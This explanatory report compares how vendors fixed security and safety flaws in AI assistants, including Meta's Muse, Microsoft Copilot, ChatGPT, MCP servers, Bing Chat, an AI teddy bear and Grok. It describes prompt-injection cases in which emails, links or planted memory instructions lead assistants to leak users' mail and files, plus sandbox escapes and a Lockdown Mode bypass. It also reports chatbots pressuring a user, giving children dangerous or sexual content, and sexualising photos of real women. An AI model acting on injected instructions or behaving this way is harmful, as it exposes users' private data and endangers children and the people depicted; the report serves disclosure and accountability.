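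Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse, a response near the bottom of the scale. It may also have fixed the flaw on its own servers, where outsiders wouldn't see the change, but Reuters mentions only the warning. A warning makes most sense if an attack depends on something the user does, such as approving a request or connecting an account. Even then, people who see many notices stop reading them, a weakness Meta's executives had identified in Sentinel's approval requests.

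The case for crediting the researcher is reasonable but weaker than the case for crediting Wardle. Reuters connects the warning to the discovery but had no comment from Meta, and it is impossible to judge how quickly the company acted without the date of the private report.

### Shared pages that strangers could find

Muse users can share what the agent has made for them by sending a link, which opens without a login. On 8 October the security firm Claroc told Meta's bug bounty programme that strangers could find these links. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that Muse put the conversation's title and a random identifier in the part of the web address that a computer looks up before it can load a page. Claroc considered the identifier long enough to resist guessing, but some companies keep searchable records of those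 lookups, so a link could end up in the records once someone had opened it.

Claroc identified more than 6,800 addresses. Washenko reported that the researchers had accessed that many conversations, but according to TechSpot they opened only a few hundred pages. Most were unremarkable. The others included a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses, income and mortgage amounts. One page held notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI lab, including the name of a contact there and the meeting time.

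Claroc's findings don't show how many people Muse exposed against their wishes, because the firm did not contact the pages' owners, some of whom may not have minded strangers reading them. It found no evidence of misuse but could not tell whether anyone else had discovered the links. The page titles were a smaller leak, often revealing the subject of a conversation to people who never opened the page.

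Meta suspended sharing on Tuesday 20 October, twelve days after the private report. Muse spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the company had paused sharing "while we review this report" and was considering changes to how people could discover the links. Claroc then rechecked 40 pages that had previously opened and got an error from every one, according to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026).

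The suspension closely matches the finding, and Clayton referred directly to the report, so Claroc's work clearly led to it. It is less clear whether the private report alone would have been enough. Meta left sharing on for twelve days and turned it off on the day the press covered the story. If Meta was still reviewing the report then, as Clayton's statement implies, publicity probably brought the suspension forward. Engineers could have been preparing a fix in the meantime, but users kept sharing pages without knowing about the problem.

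Meta had reason to be careful with sharing, because in June 2025 users of an earlier product, the Meta AI app, were publishing conversations to a public feed, often without realising it. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) reports that Meta insisted this was not a bug. Meta treated the exposure in Muse as a flaw, perhaps because Muse users had chosen to send a link to particular people rather than post to a feed.

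### The argument over immediate publication

Press accounts do not make clear whether Wardle told Meta about the Mac flaw before he published. Columbus and Malwarebytes mention no earlier private report. Meta had released the app only four days before he published, so any private warning must have given the company little notice. Wardle published before a fix was available.

The best argument for going public is that Meta then fixed the flaw in about a day. Claroc reported privately and waited twelve days for Meta to suspend sharing. An older private report took even longer. *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025) quotes a TechCrunch report about Sandeep Hodkasia, who found that users of Meta's AI chatbot could see other people's private prompts and answers. He told Meta on 26 December 2024, and the company deployed a fix 29 days later, on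 24 January 2025. Meta paid him $10,000 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug.

Publishing Wardle's warning also let people who saw it remove the Mac app or decide not to install it, at a time when downloads were rising quickly. Meta had been advertising Muse's safety, and Waichulis (2026) complains in *Security Bite* that the company had spent two weeks "telling anyone who'll listen" how secure it was. A private report would have left those claims unchallenged while people were deciding whether to trust Muse with their email.

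The case against quick publication is that attackers learned about the flaw at the same time as Meta's customers, most of whom don't follow security news. Meta's *Bug bulletin* (2022) gives the conventional view that companies should ideally find and fix bugs before anyone exploits them. Infostealers for Macs were already circulating, and criminals who had one on a victim's machine could have used Wardle's finding until the patch arrived. Quick publication can also leave readers with stale advice. Malwarebytes' article of 22 September did not mention a fix, although Wardle confirmed one the same day.

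Factors other than publicity could also explain the difference in speed. Removing one setting from an app is easier than changing the address of every shared page, and Hodkasia filed his report the day after Christmas. Meta might have removed the setting just as fast if Wardle had contacted the company privately.

A private report with a deadline of a few days would probably have been better than immediate publication. It would have kept pressure on Meta and allowed enough time for such a simple fix, without giving criminals a day to exploit the flaw first. Immediate publication probably did little harm, though, because an attacker already needed access to the Mac. Publishing Claroc's finding immediately would have been much harder to defend. Anyone who learned where to look could have read strangers' loan applications, and the people who had shared them could not have withdrawn the links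 from other companies' records.

### Internal and outside discovery compared

| Finding | When Meta knew | When the public knew | Meta's response | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes from the virtual machine | By 27 August | 5 October, from 404 Media | Fixes and tighter limits on agents, from 27 August | Patches and a partial redesign |
| Takeover through the Mac app | By 21 September; any earlier notice unknown | 21 September, from Wardle | Setting removed by 22 September | Patch |
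| Access to a user's virtual machine | Date unknown | 25 September, from The Information | Clearer warning, reported on 25 September | Warning added |
| Shared pages open to strangers | 8 October | By 20 October, from Claroc and the press | Sharing switched off on 20 October | Feature suspended |

Meta's engineers found the flaw that could have had the widest consequences. They could inspect the host machines and the internal network, which outsiders can normally reach only by breaking in. Wardle and Claroc found their flaws in the Mac app and the sharing links, which outsiders could examine as ordinary users. Strong isolation in the cloud does not protect against either kind of flaw, because an agent can stay inside its virtual machine while someone else gives it orders, or while a page it has made is at an address that strangers can find.

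The evidence is too thin to conclude that Meta concentrated on the virtual machine and neglected everything around it. The public knows about the internal findings only because someone leaked an account of one hurried push, and Meta may have fixed many flaws in the Mac app before releasing it. The bug bounty researcher also found a way into users' virtual machines, so outsiders' findings weren't limited to the software around them. Meta offers up to $300,000 for escaping a virtual machine.

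Outsiders may also have contributed to the internal discoveries. Koebler reports that at least one was related to an exploit found in July in Linux, the operating system software underneath Muse's virtual machines. In their post, the executives mention a "sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", meaning escapes from that software, but don't say who reported them.

Meta's engineers could change the system before anyone used it, which no outsider managed to do. But they could not warn the public, and users learned about the pre-launch flaws four weeks after Muse came out. If any of the engineers tried to get the launch postponed, they failed. Microsoft had delayed Recall for months when it faced public criticism.

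### What Meta left in place

Sharing returned within three days. Europa Press' *Meta reactiva la función de compartir contenido de Muse* (2026) reported on 23 October that Singleton had announced the fix and that everything people had shared earlier now had a new address. Visitors who try an old link see instructions to ask the owner for the new one. Users still share by passing on a link, so the fix patches the reported leak without redesigning sharing.

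Meta also disputed the scope of the problem, saying that the flaw affected only "artifacts", its term for items that Muse creates and users can share as pages, and not shared chats. Claroc and most press reports had described the exposed material as conversations. The distinction affects how many people were at risk, but the loan application was exposed either way.

The Mac patch did not reduce the app's broad access. A user can still let Muse read files, messages and notes on the computer as well as accounts in the cloud, so another flaw in the app could be just as damaging. A company's security staff also may not know that an employee has connected Muse to work accounts. Muse gives each user a record of what it has done, but Columbus, who investigated the problem for VentureBeat, found no equivalent for security staff. Some security staff monitor the permissions that employees grant through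 the usual sign-in screens, but that monitoring will miss a connection made by giving Muse an API key, a kind of password for software.

VentureBeat tested what an employee could do by using seven plain-language prompts to build a working application for tracking business deals. In a separate test, Muse added a row to a live online spreadsheet in nine seconds. The spreadsheet belonged to a personal account, so the test did not show that a company's controls would have failed to detect the change. Meta had not answered VentureBeat's request for comment before the article was published.

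Meta cannot remove some of what Claroc found. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) notes that the old addresses stayed on record after the pages stopped opening. Those records belong to other companies, and anyone who searches them can still read the conversation titles.

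## Records of privately reported flaws and their fixes

Few outside findings lead to public arguments like those over Recall and Muse. More often, a security firm reports a flaw privately, the vendor changes something on its own servers, and users read about it afterwards. The public record is usually a catalogue entry, a short advisory from the vendor and a blog post by the finder. These sources often include dates, so readers can check how quickly vendors act and whether one fix prevents the next flaw.

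### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could leak an organisation's confidential files and messages to a stranger who had emailed one of its employees. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question about their work later, and did not have to click on anything.

Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft the same month. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April and the full fix, on Microsoft's servers, to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

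EchoLeak stayed open for four months, a long time for a flaw that an attacker could exploit just by sending an email. It may have been hard to fix, since it defeated several protections in turn. As far as anyone knows, secrecy kept attackers from using the flaw before it was fixed.

Reddy and Gujral describe two later changes. As a patch, Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. This is closer to a redesign, because an outside email can't mislead Copilot if Copilot never reads it. But organisations have to choose the restriction, and it makes Copilot less useful to anyone whose work arrives by email.

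### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, or "critical". NIST, the standards agency that runs the US National Vulnerability Database, gave it 7.5, or "high". GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, lists both ratings.

Both scores come from the same formula, which has one part for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and another for the damage. Microsoft and NIST agreed on the first part. An attacker could work over a network, without an account, without much difficulty and without any action by the victim, which gives 3.9. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high. They disagreed on two ratings:

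| Rating | What it measures | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the attacker can reach beyond the flawed component into something protected separately | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Whether the attacker can alter data | Low | None |
| Damage part of the score | | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Final score | | 9.3 | 7.5 |

When the scope is unchanged, the formula adds the two parts, so NIST's score is 3.6 plus 3.9, or 7.5. When the scope has changed, the formula weighs the damage differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08, which raises Microsoft's sum of 8.6 to a score of 9.3. Changing the scope rating alone would have raised NIST's score to 8.6, more than the 8.2 that would have resulted from changing the integrity rating alone.

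Neither organisation gives its reasons in the entry. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2025), which compares the agency's ratings with those of another database, gives "Security boundary cross identified" as the reason for marking one flaw's scope as changed. So the disagreement over EchoLeak is probably about whether the attack crossed such a boundary. Microsoft's rating seems more sensible, because the data ended up with someone who had no right to it, though one could argue that the attack crossed no boundary, since Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer as a small alteration of data.

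The gap has little practical importance because administrators use severity scores to decide which updates to install first, and Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak for everyone. But it shows that vendors don't always play down their own flaws, though Microsoft took a narrower view of security boundaries when it rejected Hagenah's report about Recall.

### Three one-click flaws in Copilot

The security firm Varonis then found three flaws in versions of Copilot, each of which an attacker could exploit if a user clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link. The first, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), it exposed the user's name, location and details from past chats. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft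 heard about Reprompt in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026.

The second, SearchLeak, affected the search tool in the enterprise version and put emails, calendar entries and company files at risk. Microsoft fixed it on its servers and assigned it a CVE on 4 June 2026, and Varonis published its findings on 15 June. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gave the national database's score as 7.5, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the database's.

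CoSnitch, the third flaw, was also in Copilot Personal. It exposed data from the user's connected email, calendar and file services, and let an attacker plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates the private report to December 2025 and the fix to 18 August 2026, eight months later.

In its advisory, Microsoft gave CoSnitch a severity score of 8.8. It said it had "fully mitigated" the flaw, knew of no exploitation and was issuing the CVE only for transparency. Microsoft thanked three finders, one at Varonis, one with no stated employer and one who works for Microsoft. It didn't say in the advisory whether the three found the same thing or when each reported it. If they worked separately, Microsoft might have fixed CoSnitch without Varonis. Several people would also have been able to find the flaw during the months it stayed open, so criminals might have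 found it too.

Microsoft has not said what it changed, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* offers only a guess. *CoSnitch* (2026), a blog post from a small company called Fame Systems, mentions a quiet partial fix in February, which would make Microsoft's response look better. But other accounts don't mention this fix, and the post names the wrong version of Copilot, so the claim needs confirmation.

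The advisory says users don't need to do anything. Fixing the flaw requires no action from them, but the United Nations University warned that the only reliable way to remove planted instructions was to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand. If anyone used CoSnitch before August, some victims may still have those instructions in Copilot's memory.

### Why similar flaws return

The Next Web wrote that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each got past protections that the previous fix should have established. The evidence for this is thin, since Reprompt and SearchLeak were in different versions of Copilot. The order of publication can also be misleading. CoSnitch came out later, but Varonis reported it a month before Microsoft fixed Reprompt, so the two flaws were in the same product at the same time.

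When Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January, it already had a report of another attack on the same product that also began with a link, but it left most or all of that flaw unfixed until August. Microsoft also seems not to have applied what it learned from one version of Copilot to another. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the researchers say they were surprised that a technique they knew from Copilot Personal worked in the enterprise version, which was supposed to have additional protections.

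Copilot has leaked data repeatedly because Microsoft can't stop the model from taking a stranger's text as instructions. Instead, Microsoft blocks the routes by which data gets out. EchoLeak and SearchLeak, a year apart, both sent data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot's restrictions treated as safe. Microsoft has many such services, and blocking one doesn't help with the others.

A broader fix for the three one-click flaws would be to have Copilot ask the user to confirm any request that arrives through a link, which would make all three attacks harder. This would annoy people who use such links for ordinary searches, and some users would confirm without reading. Microsoft may have made this change in August. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents when Copilot prepares an answer, and deciding what it may use based on where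 each piece of text came from.

Some of the repetition also comes from where researchers look. Varonis found all three one-click flaws, and after the first it knew what to try. Catalogue entries can make flaws look more alike than they are. GCVE (2026) lists a Copilot flaw from March 2026 with almost the same description as EchoLeak, but Microsoft uses stock phrases in these entries, so the similar wording doesn't prove that the two flaws share a cause.

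### ChatGPT's repeated leaks

The security firm Radware also reported two flaws in ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes the first, reported on 18 June, which let a stranger's email make ChatGPT's research agent leak the contents of a connected Gmail inbox. OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware reported the second, ZombieAgent, in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. ZombieAgent bypassed a restriction OpenAI had put on ChatGPT's use of web addresses, so it is a clearer example than the Copilot flaws of an attack defeating an earlier protection.

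In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), the security firm Check Point Research reports that the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code had a hidden connection to the public internet, through which messages and uploaded files could leak. OpenAI closed the connection on 20 February 2026. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* notes that OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally. Check Point may have sped up the fix, but OpenAI would probably have made it anyway.

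In September 2026 Check Point published a second finding about the same environment. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) summarises it. ChatGPT ran each account's code in a separate environment, but all the environments used one internal service, which an attacker could use to pass hidden tasks to someone else's session. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT disclosed email data from the victim's connected Gmail account, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. The attacker could not target just any account, because the victim's session first had to contain a hidden instruction.

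TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* says only that OpenAI closed the path between accounts. ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (2026) says that OpenAI shut down the internal service altogether. ThreatCluster compiles summaries of other people's reports, so this detail is less certain than the rest. If it is right, OpenAI did more than patch the flaw, because shutting down a shared service also prevents misuses nobody has thought of yet. Other services that accounts share could still have the same problem.

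### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has also tried restricting what ChatGPT can do. It announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that features connecting ChatGPT to the web and other apps bring risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. The company meant the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people did not need it.

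Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, the research and agent features, connections to other services, and file downloads. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. Workplace administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available, but each one they allow makes the setting a little less safe.

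OpenAI enforces these limits with fixed rules. Clever wording can fool a filter that uses AI to judge whether a request looks suspicious, but no text in an email can turn a disabled feature back on. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting for this reason, since it removes the ability to send information out, one of three abilities he considers dangerous in combination. He also pointed out that the setting implies everyone else, on ChatGPT's default settings, isn't robustly protected against a determined attacker.

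The protection is deliberately partial. According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, injected text can still reach ChatGPT and affect its answers. The Decoder accurately called the setting "a band-aid, not a fix for prompt injections", though nobody has a fix yet.

Outside findings probably strengthened the case for Lockdown Mode, but it is hard to say how much, and no single one stands out as the cause. OpenAI's announcement doesn't credit any researcher. But Radware had shown the company two ways to get data out of ChatGPT in the previous eight months, and Lockdown Mode would have blocked ShadowLeak because it turns off the research agent. OpenAI announced the setting a week before closing the first of the paths that Check Point found.

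According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI warned that data might still leak through "newly discovered techniques" despite Lockdown Mode. In November, Check Point published one that exploited the way ChatGPT previews web pages it has written. OpenAI had isolated the preview from the rest of ChatGPT, but Check Point found a way out that Lockdown Mode did not cover. TechRadar reports that an attacker could have used it to steal data or show the user a fraudulent page.

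OpenAI added safeguards that disabled the Lockdown Mode workaround. It announced no change to which features the setting restricts or who gets it, so this was a patch. The bypass shows that fixed rules protect only the routes their designers thought to include. Still, OpenAI can close a forgotten route permanently, while an AI filter will keep missing some attacks however often OpenAI retrains it. People who handle sensitive data in ChatGPT are better off with Lockdown Mode on.

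The setting is off by default, though, so it changes nothing for most users. Unlike Microsoft, which made Recall safer by making the risky feature optional, OpenAI left the risky features on and lets users choose whether to add the protection. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the setting was not meant for everyone, but that people at higher risk would find the protection worth the loss of some functionality.

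### The fixes compared

| Flaw and finder | Product | What it exposed | Report | Fix | Publication | Kind of fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Aim Security | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Internal files and messages | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Patch, plus a reported optional restriction | None |
| ShadowLeak, Radware | ChatGPT's research agent | Gmail inboxes | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 | Patch | Unknown |
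| Reprompt, Varonis | Copilot Personal | Personal details and past chats | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Patch | Unknown |
| ZombieAgent, Radware | ChatGPT | Data from connected services | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | Unknown | Patch | Unknown |
| Hidden internet connection, Check Point | ChatGPT | Messages and uploaded files | Unknown | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | Patch | None |
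| SearchLeak, Varonis | Microsoft 365 Copilot's search tool | Emails, calendars and files | Unknown | By 15 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Patch | None |
| CoSnitch, Varonis | Copilot Personal | Connected email, calendars and files; Copilot's memory | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Unknown | None |
| Path between accounts, Check Point | ChatGPT | Gmail data and past conversations | Unknown | Unknown | 8 September 2026 | Partial redesign, if OpenAI shut down the service | Unknown |
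| Lockdown Mode bypass, Check Point | ChatGPT | Sensitive data in conversations | Unknown | By 6 November 2026 | By 6 November 2026 | Patch | Unknown |

Five of the nine flaws have both a report date and a fix date. The vendors took from about seven weeks (ShadowLeak) to eight months (CoSnitch) to fix them. OpenAI's two fixes were quicker than Microsoft's three, but five cases are too few to rank the vendors, and some flaws were much harder to repair than others. All five fixes took longer than the Muse fixes with known dates, which Meta made in days while the press was watching.

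Most of the fixes in the table are patches. A redesign should also stop the next flaw of the same kind, and only OpenAI's reported closure of the shared service has much chance of doing that for all users. Vendors may favor patches partly because a large change to Copilot or ChatGPT would break things that millions of people already use, whereas Microsoft could rebuild Recall before anyone depended on it. A private report also usually describes one attack, and the vendor can close the case by stopping it.

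### Flaws across many vendors

Microsoft and OpenAI could fix these flaws for every user at once because they run the servers. Nobody can do that for flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because many companies have written that software and their customers have installed it. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other software. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Developers use it to write small programs, called MCP servers, that let an assistant work with a particular service.

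The security firm Alt Security looked for flaws in these programs with help from its own AI testing tool. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm found dozens, and that the work with AI took three days after an initial period of human research. By 25 November 2026, developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

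One of the flaws was in a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets assistants manage cloud accounts. It allowed the researchers to get past some authentication checks in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October, thanked the researcher Yuval Elbar and recommended that users upgrade. AWS responded promptly and openly, but the fix protects only customers who install the new version. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026), a bulletin from March, covers an earlier flaw in the same program that let users get around limits on file access.

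The firm may have waited for the five flaws to be fixed before identifying them, as coordinated disclosure requires, so publicity may not be why they were fixed. Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen explained the backlog more simply, saying that companies receive so many reports of flaws that "they can't fix it all". AI has made finding flaws much faster, but somebody still has to repair each one, test the repair and persuade users to install it.

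Hen said the problems lay mainly in how developers had used MCP rather than in the protocol. In April 2026, another security firm, OX Security, blamed a different flaw on Anthropic's own design. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that Anthropic had built a dangerous way of running commands into its official MCP development kits, and that other developers unknowingly took on the risk. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), the firm raised this repeatedly from November 2025, but Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected".

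The results support OX Security's position, though Anthropic's has some merit, since software that starts other programs has to be able to run commands, and each developer can decide whose commands to accept. Tom's Hardware reported that two of the affected products, LiteLLM and Bisheng, had patches, while five others, including the programming tool Windsurf, did not. A safer default in the official kits would have protected developers who never heard about the flaw, even if Anthropic was right that the behaviour was intentional. Researchers can use a shared reporting form such as FLARE-AI to warn all the affected companies, but those companies can still choose not to act.

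### What the records leave out

Records of private reports are most useful for measuring how quickly vendors fix flaws and for comparing each fix with the flaw it was meant to close, but they have gaps even for these purposes. Four of the nine flaws in the table have no public report date, so outsiders can't tell how long the vendor took to fix them. Vendors often describe server-side fixes in a single sentence, which makes it hard to tell a patch from a redesign until someone finds another flaw.

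Statements that nobody exploited a flaw also deserve caution. Microsoft can search its own logs, but Varonis has no access to Microsoft's systems and can say only that it has seen no evidence of exploitation. Varonis also says that planting instructions in Copilot's memory leaves nothing that ordinary security tools would flag.

The larger gap is the flaws that are never recorded. Some have no entry because nobody looked for them, or because the person who found them preferred to use or sell them. Others have none because the vendor rejected the report. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three flaws; two received CVEs, and Microsoft rejected the third as working as intended. Vendors also find and fix flaws themselves without telling anyone. OpenAI already knew about ChatGPT's hidden internet connection, but the public might never have heard about it without Check Point.

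Counting recorded flaws is a poor way to compare vendors. Microsoft publishes flaws found in Copilot, which can make Copilot look worse than a product whose vendor publishes nothing. The counts also depend on which products security firms such as Varonis choose to study.

Some failures become public through the press instead. In early 2026 The Stack covered a fault that let Copilot Chat draw on emails in users' drafts and sent folders that they had labelled confidential. After the article appeared, Microsoft told the publication that it had "identified and addressed" the issue.

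## Published tests by journalists and consumer groups

Journalists and consumer groups usually test an AI assistant by using it as a customer would and publishing what it does. Many of their findings are harmful or wrong answers, which bug bounties often exclude, so the testers may have no private way to report them. Publication also reaches parents, voters and others who don't read security advisories.

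### Bing Chat's limits

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. Microsoft initially set no limit on conversation length, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Within about a week, users were posting screenshots of hostile replies. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had seen some of them when he tried the chatbot on Valentine's Day. He told The Ringer (2023) that his conversation lasted about two hours and ran to 10,000 words. On 16 February, Roose reported in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that the chatbot had told him it loved him.

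The next day Microsoft limited testers to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and its answer. Microsoft already knew about the problem, although the timing suggests that Roose caused the cap. On 15 February it wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the chatbot's first week, that conversations of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift into a tone it had not intended. It was considering a tool for starting afresh and thought most people would never have the problem. The cap it imposed two days later was a third of the 15 questions it had warned about.

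Microsoft had raised the possibility of a convenience for users, and Roose's column probably led it to impose an immediate restriction instead. Other transcripts were also circulating, though, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) connects the cap to a "flurry of incidents" involving researchers and journalists. Microsoft credited none of them by name. Its announcement attributed the change to testers' feedback, and on 21 February it wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had responded to "a handful of cases" of a kind internal testing would not typically find.

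Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went further and told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft may not have been able to find them in the lab, but it had a chance to find them before the launch. Fortune (2023) describes a user in India named Gupta who encountered similar behaviour in an earlier version months before Roose did. The chatbot told Gupta that nobody would listen to or believe a complaint.

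Microsoft loosened the limits in stages. Testers wanted longer conversations back, and on 21 February the company raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), they later rose to 15 and 150, then to 20 and 200 by 25 March. On 1 June they reached 30 and 300.

Microsoft raised the limits alongside a fix for one cause of the problems. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that in long conversations the model sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and the user's questions. Microsoft added tags that helped it keep track of who had said what. The cap had therefore kept testers out of the conversations most likely to go wrong while engineers worked on that cause.

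### ChatGPT's searchable conversations

In summer 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. Fast Company, a business magazine, searched Google and found nearly 4,500 of these conversations, according to The Washington Times (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they carried no directly identifying information but that several contained details that could help a reader work out who wrote them.

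Roose had coaxed his responses out of a chatbot, but the magazine simply ran a search. Anyone could repeat it and check the result, so OpenAI could not dismiss the result as a fluke.

Fast Company published its story on Wednesday 30 July, according to *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, a press report reposted to an Australian mailing list. In another passage, quoted by David (2025) in a reply on the list, the report describes the warning about search engines as smaller, lighter text under the tick box. OpenAI at first defended this labelling as "sufficiently clear".

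On Thursday OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company had removed the option. In a statement quoted in Willison's *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (2025), he wrote that it gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident. Users had opted in twice, first by choosing to share and then by ticking the box, but Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* suggests that some people tick boxes without reading the text beside them.

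Two of the four questions about cause, those on timing and fit, are easy to answer here. OpenAI first defended the label, then removed the feature about a day later, and what it removed was exactly what the magazine had exposed. The OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the removal to the reports and the public outcry. No other likely reason for such a quick reversal is apparent.

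OpenAI described the option as a "short-lived experiment" that had ended. Conversations already in search results had to be dealt with separately, and Bitdefender's *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy* notes that OpenAI was working with search engines to do this. People who had already read or copied a conversation could still keep it after OpenAI removed the tick box.

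### The FoloToy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its fortieth annual report on dangerous toys, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four toys that talk to children through an AI chatbot, but fully tested only three because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that encourage a child to keep playing.

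All three toys usually dodged questions about sex and drugs early in a conversation. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had the weakest protections. In its default setting, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, Kumma told testers where people keep knives, pills and matches. It also discussed explicit sexual topics at length and introduced some that the testers had not mentioned.

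FoloToy and OpenAI both acted within about a week after PIRG released its report on 13 November. FoloToy told PIRG that it had temporarily suspended sales of all its products because of "the concerns raised in your report" and was auditing their safety, according to Matthews (2025). OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported on 20 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies.

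FoloToy's statement makes clear what prompted the withdrawal. OpenAI's part is more awkward. Before publication, it had told PIRG that its rules require businesses to keep minors safe and that it monitors for violations, but neither had kept Kumma off the market. OpenAI also doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, yet other companies were building those models into toys for much younger children.

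OPB lists Kumma's advice on lighting matches among the findings that preceded the suspension. Murray and colleagues obtained the detailed version of that advice after switching the bear to a model from another company, Mistral. FoloToy let buyers choose between models, so OpenAI could not have made Kumma safe by fixing GPT-4o alone.

The bear later returned to FoloToy's website at the same price, according to a report carried by LexisNexis, and now runs on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy's audit may have led to better protections. But changing supplier also allowed the company to sell the bear without OpenAI's permission, and a different model does not by itself make a toy safe. Parents would need a new test of the same kind to know whether Kumma had improved.

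OpenAI's suspension applied only to FoloToy. Miko 3, a small robot marketed for children aged five to ten, had also told the testers where to find matches when the user's age was set to five.

### Grok's image restrictions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to edit them to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted its results publicly, so outsiders could count them without making requests themselves. Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and found that Grok had fully complied with at least 21. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined about 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

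On 9 January X allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account, although people who didn't pay could still use Grok's separate app. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from creating such images in countries where they are illegal.

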